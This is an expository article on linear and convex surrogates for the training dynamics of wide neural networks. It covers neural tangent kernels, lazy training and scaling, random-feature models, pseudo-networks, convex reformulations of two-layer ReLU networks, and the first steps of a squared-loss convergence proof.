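# Linear and convex surrogates for the training dynamics of wide neural networks

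## Wide networks, gradient descent and the idea of a coupling

In the theory of deep learning, a surrogate is a simpler model that theorists analyse in place of a neural network. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them until its outputs match a set of examples. The equations that describe this process have no known solution for most networks. But near the random weights where training starts, a very wide network behaves much like a model that is linear in its weights, and linear models are well understood. Since about 2017, theorists have used this fact to prove theorems about training. They analyse the linear model, or a closely related convex one, and then show that the real network stays close to it throughout training.

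### The network and its training

Most of the proofs concern a two-layer network. Its input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and it has $m$ hidden units. Unit $r$ has its own weight vector $w_r$. It computes the inner product $w_r \cdot x$ and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, the activation function. A weighted sum of the units gives the output:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\, \sigma(w_r \cdot x).$$

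The number $m$ is the width. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$. A ReLU unit passes on a positive inner product unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, so for any input each unit is either on or off. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) study this network in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. They initialise it by drawing each $w_r$ from a standard Gaussian and setting each $a_r$ to $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and then train only the hidden weights $w_r$. The factor $1/\sqrt{m}$ keeps the initial output at a moderate size whatever the width, because $m$ terms with random signs add up to something of order $\sqrt{m}$.

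A loss function measures how badly the network fits $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$. The squared loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)^2.$$

The usual loss for sorting inputs into two classes, labeled $+1$ and $-1$, is the logistic loss, $\sum_i \log(1 + e^{-y_i f(x_i)})$. It is small when every output has the same sign as its label and a large magnitude, but it never reaches zero.

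Gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the list $\theta$ of all trained weights, then takes a small step downhill: $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla L(\theta_k)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version used in practice, estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Theorists often let the step size shrink to zero. The steps then merge into a smooth path, called the gradient flow, which satisfies $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$.

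### Why non-convexity is an obstacle

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Every point where a smooth convex function has zero gradient is a global minimum, so gradient descent cannot stop anywhere else. Both losses above are convex in the network's outputs. But Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020) explain in *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* that, among the weights, this convexity holds only for the output weights $a_r$. The loss is not convex in the hidden weights, which act through $\sigma$, so gradient descent can stop at a point that is not a global minimum.

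A network with two hidden units can show this. The input is a single number, both output weights are fixed at 1, and we omit the scaling factor, so $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$. There are two training examples, $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, both with label 1. The weights $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ both fit them perfectly. At the midpoint, $(0, 0)$, the network outputs zero and the squared loss is 1, so the loss is not convex. If gradient descent starts at $(0.2, 0.3)$, both units are off at $x = -1$, so that example contributes nothing to the gradient. The weights grow to $(0.45, 0.55)$, which fits $x = 1$, and stay there with a loss of one half. If gradient descent starts at $(0.2, -0.3)$, it reaches a perfect fit.

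With two units, small random starting weights lead to the bad outcome half the time. With $m$ units, the bad outcome happens only if all $m$ weights start with the same sign, which has probability $2^{1-m}$. Real data are far more complicated than this example, but the general proofs also rely on width and a random start.

In practice, gradient descent fits training data so reliably that this became a puzzle. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, then trained standard image networks on the result without retuning. An Inception network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test images, which is chance level. A plain network with one hidden layer of 512 units reached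 99.34% on random training labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, training accuracy on random labels was 95.20%. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. However, AlexNet, an older image network, did not converge on random labels when training included a penalty on large weights.

The experiment is best known for the trouble it made for theories of generalisation, which try to explain performance on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if these networks did well on new images because the functions available to them were effectively simple, they should have failed to fit random labels. The experiment also makes the success of optimisation harder to explain, because random labels contain no pattern that could make the search easier, and yet a local method brings a non-convex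 loss to zero, or very nearly. The size of the network does not explain much. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer ReLU network with only $2n + d$ weights that can reproduce any labels on $n$ examples, so perfect weights certainly exist, but Du and colleagues reply that their existence is no reason for gradient descent to find them. Surrogates were built mainly to explain why gradient descent does find them.

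### Linearising at the initial weights

The forward map is the function that takes the weights to the network's outputs on the data. Its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights $\theta_0$ gives, for each input $x$,

$$f(x; \theta) \approx f(x; \theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is the linearised model. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, stress what is linear about it: the output is linear in the change of the weights, and usually not in the input. The ReLU network above makes the difference easy to see. If only the hidden weights train, its linearised model works out as

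$$f^{\mathrm{lin}}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\, \mathbf{1}[w_r(0) \cdot x \ge 0]\; w_r \cdot x,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the original network, except that the initial weights $w_r(0)$ now decide for good which units are on for which inputs. Double every $w_r$ and the output doubles. Move $x$ around, though, and different units come into play, so the model can still represent a curved function of its input. A convex loss applied to a model that is linear in its weights is convex in those weights, and the usual guarantees return.

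The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x; \theta)$ is itself a list of numbers attached to the input $x$, and the literature treats it as a feature vector, the tangent features of $x$. Comparing the features of two inputs gives a kernel. Informally, a kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The formal condition, as Daniely (2017), in *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network*, states it, is that for any finite set of inputs the table of pairwise scores is a positive semi-definite matrix, meaning a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Inner products of feature vectors always meet this condition. The tangent kernel is the inner product of tangent features,

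$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x'; \theta),$$

and it has a concrete meaning: a small training step that corrects the output at $x'$ also moves the output at $x$, by an amount proportional to $K(x, x')$.

With this kernel, the training dynamics fit in a few lines. Let $r_i = y_i - f(x_i)$ be the error on example $i$, and $r$ the vector of all $n$ errors, the residual. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the weights move according to

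$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \sum_{j} r_j\, \nabla_\theta f(x_j; \theta).$$

By the chain rule, the output on example $i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d f(x_i)}{dt} = \nabla_\theta f(x_i; \theta) \cdot \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \sum_j K_{ij}(t)\, r_j,$$

where $K(t)$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of tangent kernel values between training inputs at time $t$. The labels do not move, so

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -K(t)\, r.$$

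We have made no approximations so far, and the equation holds for any smooth network, wide or narrow. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) includes a version checked by the proof assistant Lean, as one step in a complete convergence proof for two-layer networks. That proof requires widths far larger than those used in practice.

All the difficulty now sits in $K(t)$, which changes because the weights change. In the linearised model the tangent features are constant, so the kernel keeps its initial value $K(0)$ and the equation becomes linear. Its solution is

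$$r(t) = e^{-K(0)\,t}\, r(0).$$

The component of the residual along an eigenvector of $K(0)$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$. The smallest eigenvalue therefore sets the slowest rate of fitting, and if it is positive, the model eventually fits every label, even if the labels are random.

The two-unit network obeys this rule exactly, because in both runs no unit ever switches on or off at a training example. From $(0.2, -0.3)$ the matrix $K$ is the identity, and both errors decay like $e^{-t}$. From $(0.2, 0.3)$ it is

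$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the zero eigenvalue belongs to the example at $x = -1$, whose error never moves. The linearised problem is convex here too, and gradient descent does reach its global minimum. That minimum just isn't zero. A proof that training succeeds therefore needs a positive smallest eigenvalue as well as convexity.

The frozen equation also determines the output at inputs outside the training set. Lee and colleagues give the formula

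$$f_t^{\mathrm{lin}}(x) = f_0(x) + K_0(x, X)\, K(0)^{-1} \big(I - e^{-K(0)\,t}\big)\, r(0),$$

where $f_0(x)$ is the initial output and $K_0(x, X)$ is the row of initial kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs. Anyone who has the kernel and the initial outputs can compute the linearised model's prediction at any moment of training without running the training.

For the logistic loss, the chain rule gives the same kind of equation, with the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs in place of the residual. That gradient is a nonlinear function of the outputs, so freezing the kernel no longer makes the equation linear. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) makes this point for general losses and adds that the linearised dynamics are still much easier to understand than the network's own. Convexity still holds, and proofs for classification rely on it.

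### How small changes add up

The weights can stay close to their random initial values while the outputs move all the way to the labels, because small changes in many units add up. For an input of length 1, suppose every weight vector $w_r$ moves a distance $1/\sqrt{m}$ in whichever direction raises the output. Each active unit's contribution changes by that distance times the prefactor $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is $1/m$. About half of the $m$ units are active, so the output changes by about one half, which is comparable to the size of the labels. At a width of 10,000, each weight vector moves only 0.01 to produce this change, compared with an initial length of about $\sqrt{d}$.

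Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*, explain the effect by cancellation. The random part of the weights is large, but its contributions to the output mostly cancel, while the contributions from the small part that training adds reinforce one another.

The same arithmetic shows why the Taylor expansion can be accurate. For a smooth activation, the second-order correction from one unit is of order $\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \cdot \big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\big)^2 = m^{-3/2}$, so all $m$ units together contribute at most about $m^{-1/2}$, or 0.01 at a width of 10,000. For ReLU, the error comes from units that switch on or off. A unit can switch for a given input only if its inner product with that input started within $1/\sqrt{m}$ of zero, and only a fraction of roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$ started that close.

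Measurements show the same pattern. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits, for about 131,000 steps, at a range of widths. The relative change in the weights fell as one over the square root of the width in the first and last layers, and as one over the width in the layers between.

### Coupling

The count above assumes that the weights move only a distance of order $1/\sqrt{m}$. A proof has to establish this, because it depends on how long training lasts and how fast the errors shrink. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, observe that a smooth model and its linearisation always follow nearly the same path at the beginning of training. They reserve the name lazy training for the less expected case in which the two paths stay close until the algorithm stops, which is what a theorem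 has to prove.

This use of the term "coupling" comes from Li and Liang, who argue that width and random initialisation tightly couple SGD on the network, near the initial weights, to "another learning process that has a benign optimization landscape". In this literature a coupling is a proof that the network and its surrogate, started at the same weights, stay close during training. The argument bounds the gap between the two, or between their gradients, over some number of steps. It then shows that the surrogate reaches a low loss within that number of steps, and concludes that the network does too.

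The plan works only if the surrogate reduces the loss while the bound still holds. In Li and Liang's setting, the surrogate uses the on/off pattern of the initial weights throughout. In a wider network, a given unit is less likely to switch on or off for a given example within a fixed number of steps, so the two processes agree for longer. The number of steps needed to reduce the loss hardly changes with width, so in a wide enough network the processes agree for long enough to reduce it.

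This method is limited by construction, because a network that stays close to its surrogate throughout training develops no tangent features beyond those it drew at random at initialization. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, derives the frozen-kernel dynamics for string theorists and then tells them to complain: "This cannot be the crux of deep learning."

### Origins

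The main ideas appeared within two years. In early 2017 Daniely proved that SGD on a large enough network learns a function that competes with the best one in a kernel space defined by the architecture and the random initialisation. The proof starts from the fact that optimising the last layer alone is a convex problem, and Fang and colleagues remark that only the last layer's updates contribute to the convergence it proves. In June 2018 Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) brought in the lower layers with *Neural Tangent Kernel*, which named the tangent kernel and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. The same year, Li and Liang studied classification at finite width, but the width they require grows as the target error shrinks. By October Du and colleagues had removed that dependence for the squared loss and proved convergence to zero training loss at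 a fixed finite width. In December 2018 Chizat and colleagues circulated a note arguing that the effect comes from a choice of scale, often an implicit one, and that neither width nor neural networks are essential to it. They argued that almost any smooth model with an initial output near zero will train lazily if its output is multiplied by a large enough constant.

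## Choosing the surrogate and the scaling

The first step in a coupling proof is to choose a simpler model to stand in for the network, and a factor to multiply the network's output by, including how fast that factor shrinks as the network gets wider. With the wrong factor, the network does not stay close to its linearisation, however wide it is.

Four surrogates are in common use. The linearised finite network is the Taylor expansion of a particular network around its initial weights. The infinite-width kernel is the limit of the tangent kernel as the number of hidden units grows. A random-feature model fixes the hidden weights at their random values and trains only the last layer. A pseudo-network is a ReLU network whose units keep the on/off pattern of the initial weights. The table compares them for $n$ training examples, $m$ hidden units, $p$ trained weights and a single output.

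| Surrogate | Random part | Computation and cost | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised finite network | Initial weights, and so the features | $n$ gradients of length $p$; then a kernel matrix (about $n^2p$ operations, and $n^3$ to solve) or ordinary gradient descent | Training loss and test predictions of one particular network |
| Infinite-width kernel | Initial output only | $n^2$ kernel values, at a cost independent of width, and $n^3$ to solve | Training loss, and the spread of test predictions over random starts |
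| Random features | Frozen hidden weights | $nm$ feature values, and about $nm^2$ operations for least squares | Both, exactly, but for a network with an untrained hidden layer |
| Pseudo-network | Initial on/off pattern | $nm$ on/off values; each training step costs about as much as the network's own | Both; proofs use it mainly for classification |

### Linearising one particular network

The linearised finite network has the same initial output and random features as the real one, so anyone who trains a network can build its linearisation and compare the two input by input. Size makes this difficult, because each example has as many features as the network has weights, and the kernel matrix has a row for every output on every example. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and ten classes, the matrix has 500,000 rows and takes up about a terabyte in single precision. Lee and colleagues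 avoided the matrix by running SGD with momentum on the linearised model itself, which let them compare a wide residual network, an image network with shortcut connections between its layers, with its linearisation on all of CIFAR-10.

A coupling between the network and its surrogate can cover outputs on the training data alone or on new inputs as well. In *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) consider agreement at a random test point more important for statistics, because the two models then also have similar test errors.

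### Letting the width go to infinity

A finite network's tangent kernel depends on the random draw of its weights, which makes its eigenvalues hard to control. Jacot and colleagues remove the randomness by letting the widths of the hidden layers in a fully connected network of any depth grow to infinity. They prove that the tangent kernel at initialization converges to a fixed function of its two inputs, determined only by the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. In this limit, the kernel stays at that function over any fixed training time, provided the errors that drive training stay bounded, as they do for the squared loss.

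For the two-layer ReLU network with trained hidden weights, the statement about the start is just the law of large numbers. The tangent kernel is

$$K(x,x') = (x \cdot x')\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^m \mathbf{1}[w_r \cdot x \ge 0]\,\mathbf{1}[w_r \cdot x' \ge 0],$$

the inner product of the inputs times the fraction of units that are on for both. As $m$ grows, the fraction approaches a probability that depends only on the angle $\varphi$ between the inputs:

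$$K_\infty(x,x') = (x \cdot x')\, \frac{\pi - \varphi}{2\pi}.$$

Two inputs of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart have an inner product of 1/2, and a third of the units are active on both, so their kernel value is 1/6. The kernel value of either input with itself is 1/2.

Deeper networks need a recursion. Let $\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x,x')$ be the covariance between the values that a unit in layer $\ell$ receives for the two inputs, before it applies $\sigma$. If $(u,v)$ is a Gaussian pair with these covariances, then, apart from a constant for the bias terms, $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)\sigma(v)]$. Write $\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u)\sigma'(v)]$ for the same average with the derivative of $\sigma$. The limiting kernel $\Theta$ starts from $\Theta^{(1)} = \Sigma^{(1)}$ and grows layer by layer:

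$$\Theta^{(\ell+1)} = \Theta^{(\ell)}\,\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)} + \Sigma^{(\ell+1)}.$$

The last term comes from the top layer's weights, and the product before it comes from all the layers below. For ReLU the averages have closed forms, so we can compute the kernel matrix without building a network. Jacot and colleagues also prove that the limiting kernel is positive definite for distinct inputs on the unit sphere if the activation is not a polynomial. The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is then positive, which is required for a convergence proof.

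The theorem only covers the case where the layer widths go to infinity one after another, not together. Its training result assumes an activation with a bounded second derivative, which excludes ReLU, although Jacot and colleagues remark that smoothness does not seem strictly necessary. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, so it does not cover any network of finite width.

Lee and colleagues bound the gap between a wide network and its linearisation during training. They assume the squared loss, hidden layers of equal width $m$, an infinite-width kernel whose smallest eigenvalue on the training data, $\lambda_{\min}$, is positive, and a step size below $2/(\lambda_{\min} + \lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the kernel's largest eigenvalue on the same data. With probability close to 1, the outputs of the network and its linearisation then differ by at most order $1/\sqrt{m}$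 throughout training at any given input of length up to 1. The tangent kernel changes by at most the same order. The constants are unspecified, so the result does not give the width at which these bounds begin to hold.

In their measurements, the kernel of a finite network moved by roughly $1/m$ during training. At initialization, it differs from the infinite-width kernel by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is much more. A network's own initial kernel is therefore the better surrogate for predicting what that network will do, and their experiments support this. The infinite-width kernel is more useful in proofs, because its eigenvalues do not depend on the random initialization. Many proofs use both kernels. They assume that the infinite-width kernel has a positive smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$, then show that the finite kernel is close enough for its smallest eigenvalue to be at least a large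 fraction of $\lambda_0$.

The limit also exists for many architectures other than fully connected networks. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so its layers can't be widened one at a time. Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, therefore replaced the layer-by-layer induction with a general calculus for networks built from matrix multiplications and nonlinear functions, including those with convolutions, batch normalisation and attention. The gradient calculation reuses the transposes of the weight matrices used to compute the output. Earlier derivations treated each matrix and its transpose as independent, which is false but makes the calculation easy. Yang proves that this shortcut gives the right kernel if the output weights have mean zero, are independent of all the others and appear nowhere else in the network. Without that condition, the kernel can be wrong.

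That result concerns the random start. Yang and Littwin (2021) extend it to training in *Tensor Programs IIb*. For SGD on one example at a time, they prove that as the width grows, the network's output at any input converges to the output of gradient descent with the fixed infinite-width kernel. The shortcut no longer works here because, after a single step, it would delete the lower layers' contribution to learning. The theorem is general, but it keeps the data and the number of steps fixed while the width goes to infinity and gives no convergence rate, so it cannot show that a transformer of some stated width reaches a low loss. Momentum and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, fit the same framework, but the kernel then generally changes from step to step.

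### Training only the last layer

If the hidden weights keep their random values and only the output weights $a_r$ train, the network is already linear in everything that trains. It is identical to its linearisation at every width, so no coupling is necessary. The features of an input $x$ are the outputs of the hidden units, $\sigma(w_r \cdot x)$, and the kernel is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^m \sigma(w_r \cdot x)\,\sigma(w_r \cdot x').$$

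With a convex loss the whole problem is convex, which is the fact behind Daniely's early proof.

This model also has the clearest statistical interpretation. Lee and colleagues note that in the infinite-width limit, the random initial function is a draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Training only the last layer to convergence on the squared loss gives predictions that follow the exact Bayesian posterior with that Gaussian process as the prior. If all the layers train, the predictions are still Gaussian across random initializations, but they do not match the posterior of any probabilistic model.

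A random-feature model has only a small fraction of the features of a linearised two-layer network with both layers trained. Misiakiewicz and Montanari split that network into $m$ random features, one per unit, and $md$ tangent features, $d$ per unit. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $d = 3{,}072$, so a network with 1,000 units has 1,000 random features and about three million tangent features. Fang and colleagues report that random features work well on certain problems but do worse than trained networks on many practical tasks, including image classification. A good match between a random-feature model and its theory is therefore weak evidence about a network whose hidden layers are trained.

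### Freezing the on/off pattern

If only the hidden weights of a two-layer ReLU network train, the pseudo-network is the same function as the linearised model. The two differ when the output weights also train, because unit $r$ contributes $a_r$ times $w_r \cdot x$, a product of two trained quantities, and freezing the activation pattern no longer makes the model linear in the weights.

The advantage of the pseudo-network is that we can prove it stays close to the network by bounding the number of switched units, without estimating a Taylor remainder. If no unit has switched at a training example, the network and the pseudo-network with the same weights have exactly the same output there and the same gradient with respect to the hidden weights. Li and Liang built their classification proof on this surrogate.

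### Dividing by √m or by m

How far the hidden weights move depends on the factor in front of the sum. Write the network as

$$f(x) = s \sum_{r=1}^m a_r\, \sigma(w_r \cdot x),$$

with signs $a_r = \pm 1$, inputs of length 1, and labels of order 1. An error of order 1 reaches the weight vector $w_r$ only through the factor $s$, so gradient flow moves $w_r$ at a speed of order $s$. The tangent kernel is a sum of $m$ terms, each with a factor $s^2$, so it is of order $s^2m$, and the errors take a time of order $1/(s^2m)$ to decay. Speed multiplied by time gives the distance that one neuron travels:

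$$s \times \frac{1}{s^2 m} = \frac{1}{s\,m}.$$

| Order of magnitude | $s = 1/\sqrt{m}$ | $s = 1/m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one weight vector | $1/\sqrt{m}$ | $1/m$ |
| Tangent kernel | $1$ | $1/m$ |
| Time to fit the labels | $1$ | $m$ |
| Distance one weight vector moves | $1/\sqrt{m}$ | $1$ |
| Initial output | $1$ | $1/\sqrt{m}$ |

With the factor $1/\sqrt{m}$, each weight vector moves less in a wider network, whereas with $1/m$ it moves a distance of order 1 at every width. This movement can change $w_r \cdot x$ by as much as its typical starting value, so a sizeable share of the units may switch on or off. For a smooth activation, the second-order terms add up to about $m \cdot \frac{1}{m} \cdot 1^2 = 1$, which is as large as the linear terms, so the linearised model no longer approximates the network well. People who use the $1/m$ scaling usually multiply the step size by $m$ to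 offset the slow training caused by the smaller kernel. This reduces the number of training steps but not the distance the weights must move.

Fang and colleagues reach the same estimate in other notation. With a prefactor $\alpha/m$, each neuron moves a distance of order $1/\alpha$, and the kernel regime needs $\alpha$ of order $\sqrt{m}$. Chizat and colleagues show more generally that if the units' contributions average to zero at the start, a wide two-layer network trains lazily whenever $m$ times the prefactor tends to infinity. $1/\sqrt{m}$ is one of many prefactors that meet this condition. With a prefactor of $1/m$, the dynamics instead converge to a mean-field limit, which describes the units by a distribution that changes during training.

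Ordinary code draws the initial weights with a variance of one over the layer's width instead of putting such a factor in front of the sum. This gives the same random function at the start but different gradients. Lee and colleagues show that the two conventions train identically if each layer's step size is rescaled by a factor that depends on width. In an example from Jacot and colleagues, a step size of 1.0 in their convention behaves much like 0.01 in an ordinary network of width 100. Initialising a network in the usual way and lowering the step size in inverse proportion to its width therefore amounts to choosing the $1/\sqrt{m}$ scaling, which is the implicit choice that Chizat and colleagues refer to.

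### Making the initial output zero

Under the $1/\sqrt{m}$ scaling, the network starts as a random function whose size does not shrink with width. For the two-layer ReLU network and an input of length 1, the initial output has a standard deviation of about 0.71, while the labels are $\pm 1$. Training removes this noise at the training inputs but not elsewhere. Lee and colleagues split their formula for the linearised prediction into a part that depends on the labels and a remainder,

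$$f_0(x) - K_0(x,X)\,K(0)^{-1}\big(I - e^{-K(0)t}\big)\, f_0(X),$$

where $f_0(X)$ is the vector of initial outputs on the training inputs. At a training input the remainder decays to zero. At a new input it converges to the gap between the initial function and the kernel's guess at that function from its values on the training set. This gap differs from one random start to the next. If the initial output is zero, the remainder vanishes, and the trained linearised model is simply kernel regression on the labels.

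There are two simple ways to make the network's initial output zero. The first is to draw $m/2$ hidden weight vectors with their signs, then give each neuron a twin with the same hidden weights and the opposite sign, so that their contributions cancel at every input. The twins' gradients have opposite signs, so the twins move apart during training and their effects on the output add. The tangent kernel contains only products of a sign with itself, so the cancellation does not affect it. It equals the kernel of $m/2$ independent neurons, which has the same infinite-width limit as the kernel of $m$ independent neurons but somewhat more random fluctuation.

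The other way is to subtract the initial function by training $f(x;\theta) - f_0(x)$, where $f_0(x) = f(x;\theta_0)$ is a frozen copy of the starting network. This leaves the tangent features unchanged but requires storing and running a second network. It amounts to adding $f_0(x_i)$ to each label before training and subtracting $f_0(x)$ from each prediction afterwards.

Zero initial output matters even more in proofs that multiply the model by a large scale factor $\alpha$, because this also enlarges the initial output. With $\alpha = 100$, the network above would start with outputs of magnitude around 71, and training would mostly consist of removing them. Chizat and colleagues therefore assume zero initial output in their general theorem on lazy training.

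### Exact convex reformulations

A separate line of work makes the training problem convex without staying near the initial weights. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, consider a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained and a weight-decay penalty of strength $\beta > 0$:

$$\min_{w,\,a}\; \frac12 \Big\| \sum_{j=1}^m \mathrm{ReLU}(Xw_j)\, a_j - y \Big\|^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j=1}^m \big(\|w_j\|^2 + a_j^2\big).$$

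Here $X$ is the matrix with the training inputs as rows, and $y$ is the vector of labels. As $w$ ranges over all possible weight vectors, a single unit can produce only finitely many on/off patterns on the $n$ examples. Let $D_1, \dots, D_P$ be the diagonal matrices of zeros and ones that record them. The convex program has two vectors, $p_i$ and $q_i$, for each pattern:

$$\min_{p,\,q}\; \frac12 \Big\| \sum_{i=1}^P D_i X (p_i - q_i) - y \Big\|^2 + \beta \sum_{i=1}^P \big(\|p_i\| + \|q_i\|\big),$$

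subject to $(2D_i - I)Xp_i \ge 0$ and $(2D_i - I)Xq_i \ge 0$ for every $i$. The constraints ensure that $p_i$ and $q_i$, used as weight vectors, would really produce the pattern $D_i$.

Pilanci and Ergen prove through convex duality that the two problems have the same optimal value if the network is wide enough, and $n+1$ units always suffice. The equality also follows from an elementary argument. Doubling $a_j$ and halving $w_j$ leaves the output unchanged, so at an optimum they contribute equally to the unit's penalty, which then equals $\beta$ times the length of $a_jw_j$. If $a_j$ is positive, this product is the $p_i$ for the unit's pattern, and units with negative $a_j$ give the $q_i$. Two units with the same pattern and sign can be merged by adding their vectors, which keeps the output and cannot raise the penalty. Conversely, each nonzero $p_i$ becomes a unit with hidden weights $p_i/\sqrt{\|p_i\|}$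 and output weight $\sqrt{\|p_i\|}$.

The price is the number of patterns. For data of rank $r$ (in this passage $r$ is the rank of $X$, not the residual), it is at most

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k} \;\le\; 2r\Big(\frac{e(n-1)}{r}\Big)^r,$$

which the literature abbreviates to order $r(n/r)^r$. A hundred examples in the plane allow at most 200 patterns. A hundred examples in ten dimensions allow nearly four trillion. For fixed rank, the cost of solving the program is polynomial in $n$, but it is exponential in the rank, and Pilanci and Ergen point out that this cannot be improved unless P = NP.

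Recent work therefore draws random vectors $h_i$, keeps only the patterns they produce, and solves the smaller program. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) shows that with $m/2$ random patterns, the smaller program comes within a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ of the optimum, in time of order $d^3m^3$. Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, sample patterns for a two-layer network on top of a frozen language model, and train the added network to predict which of two responses people prefer. Their guarantee of a global optimum covers only the added network.

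With sampled patterns, the convex program comes close to the pseudo-network. In *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci, 2025), fixed vectors $h_i$ determine which examples each unit responds to, and the model is linear in the remaining weights. Its features, $\mathbf{1}[h_i \cdot x \ge 0]\,x$, are the tangent features of a two-layer ReLU network up to sign and scale. The two methods differ in which fit they select. Gradient flow on the linearised model with the squared loss ends at the fitting weights closest to the start, which tends to spread small changes over many units. The convex program penalises the sum of the weight vectors' lengths, which sets many of these vectors to zero and leaves a network with few active units.

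The equivalence concerns optimal values and implies nothing about the path gradient descent takes. Prakhya and Yurtsever (2026), in *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting*, make the same distinction for networks without activation functions: two parameterisations can share their global optima and still train differently. Suppose both layers train in the earlier two-unit example, with inputs $1$ and $-1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The convex program has an optimal value of 0.19, attained by a network with one positive and one negative hidden weight. But gradient flow from hidden weights $(0.2, 0.3)$ and output weights of 1 never activates a unit at $x = -1$ and converges to a value of 0.595.

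## Proving that training stays close: the squared-loss argument step by step

Du and colleagues prove that gradient flow drives the squared loss of a wide enough two-layer ReLU network to zero, then extend the result to gradient descent with finite steps. They train only the hidden weights, use the $1/\sqrt{m}$ scaling, and assume that all inputs have length 1. The proof uses only linear algebra and elementary probability.

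Write $u(t)$ for the vector of outputs on the $n$ training examples at time $t$, so that the residual is $y - u(t)$. As before, it obeys

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(y-u(t)\big) = -K(t)\,\big(y-u(t)\big),$$

where $K(t)$ is the tangent kernel matrix on the training inputs. In this network, the weights enter $K(t)$ only through the pattern of which units are on for which inputs. The kernel therefore changes only when units switch, and a unit switches only if its weights move far enough to cross a threshold. The proof shows that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel starts out positive, and that training moves the weights too little to destroy it.

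The same example illustrates each step. Its inputs are two unit vectors 60 degrees apart, with labels $+1$ and $-1$. The network's units come in cancelling pairs, so its initial output is zero.

### The limit kernel has a positive smallest eigenvalue

Let $K^\infty$ be the infinite-width kernel matrix on the training inputs. In the two-point example, the closed form for ReLU gives

$$K^\infty = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/6 \\ 1/6 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

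The kernel has eigenvalues $2/3$ along $(1,1)$ and $1/3$ along $(1,-1)$. The residual starts at $(1,-1)$, the slow direction, so with this kernel it would decay as $e^{-t/3}$.

Du and colleagues prove that the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ of $K^\infty$ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. In the infinite-width limit, the feature of input $x_i$ is the function of the weight vector $w$ that equals $x_i$ where $w \cdot x_i \ge 0$ and zero elsewhere. The entries of $K^\infty$ are the average inner products of these functions over Gaussian $w$. So $K^\infty$ has a zero eigenvalue only if some linear combination of the functions, with coefficients $\alpha_i$ that are not all zero, is zero for almost every $w$.

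We can rule this out by examining where the features jump. Feature $i$ jumps by $x_i$ across the hyperplane $w \cdot x_i = 0$ and is constant everywhere else. If no two inputs are parallel, the $n$ hyperplanes are all different, and hyperplane $i$ contains a point that lies on none of the others. When $w$ crosses hyperplane $i$ at that point, every other feature keeps its value, so the weighted sum changes by $\alpha_i x_i$. But the sum is zero on both sides, so $\alpha_i = 0$. The same argument applies to every $i$.

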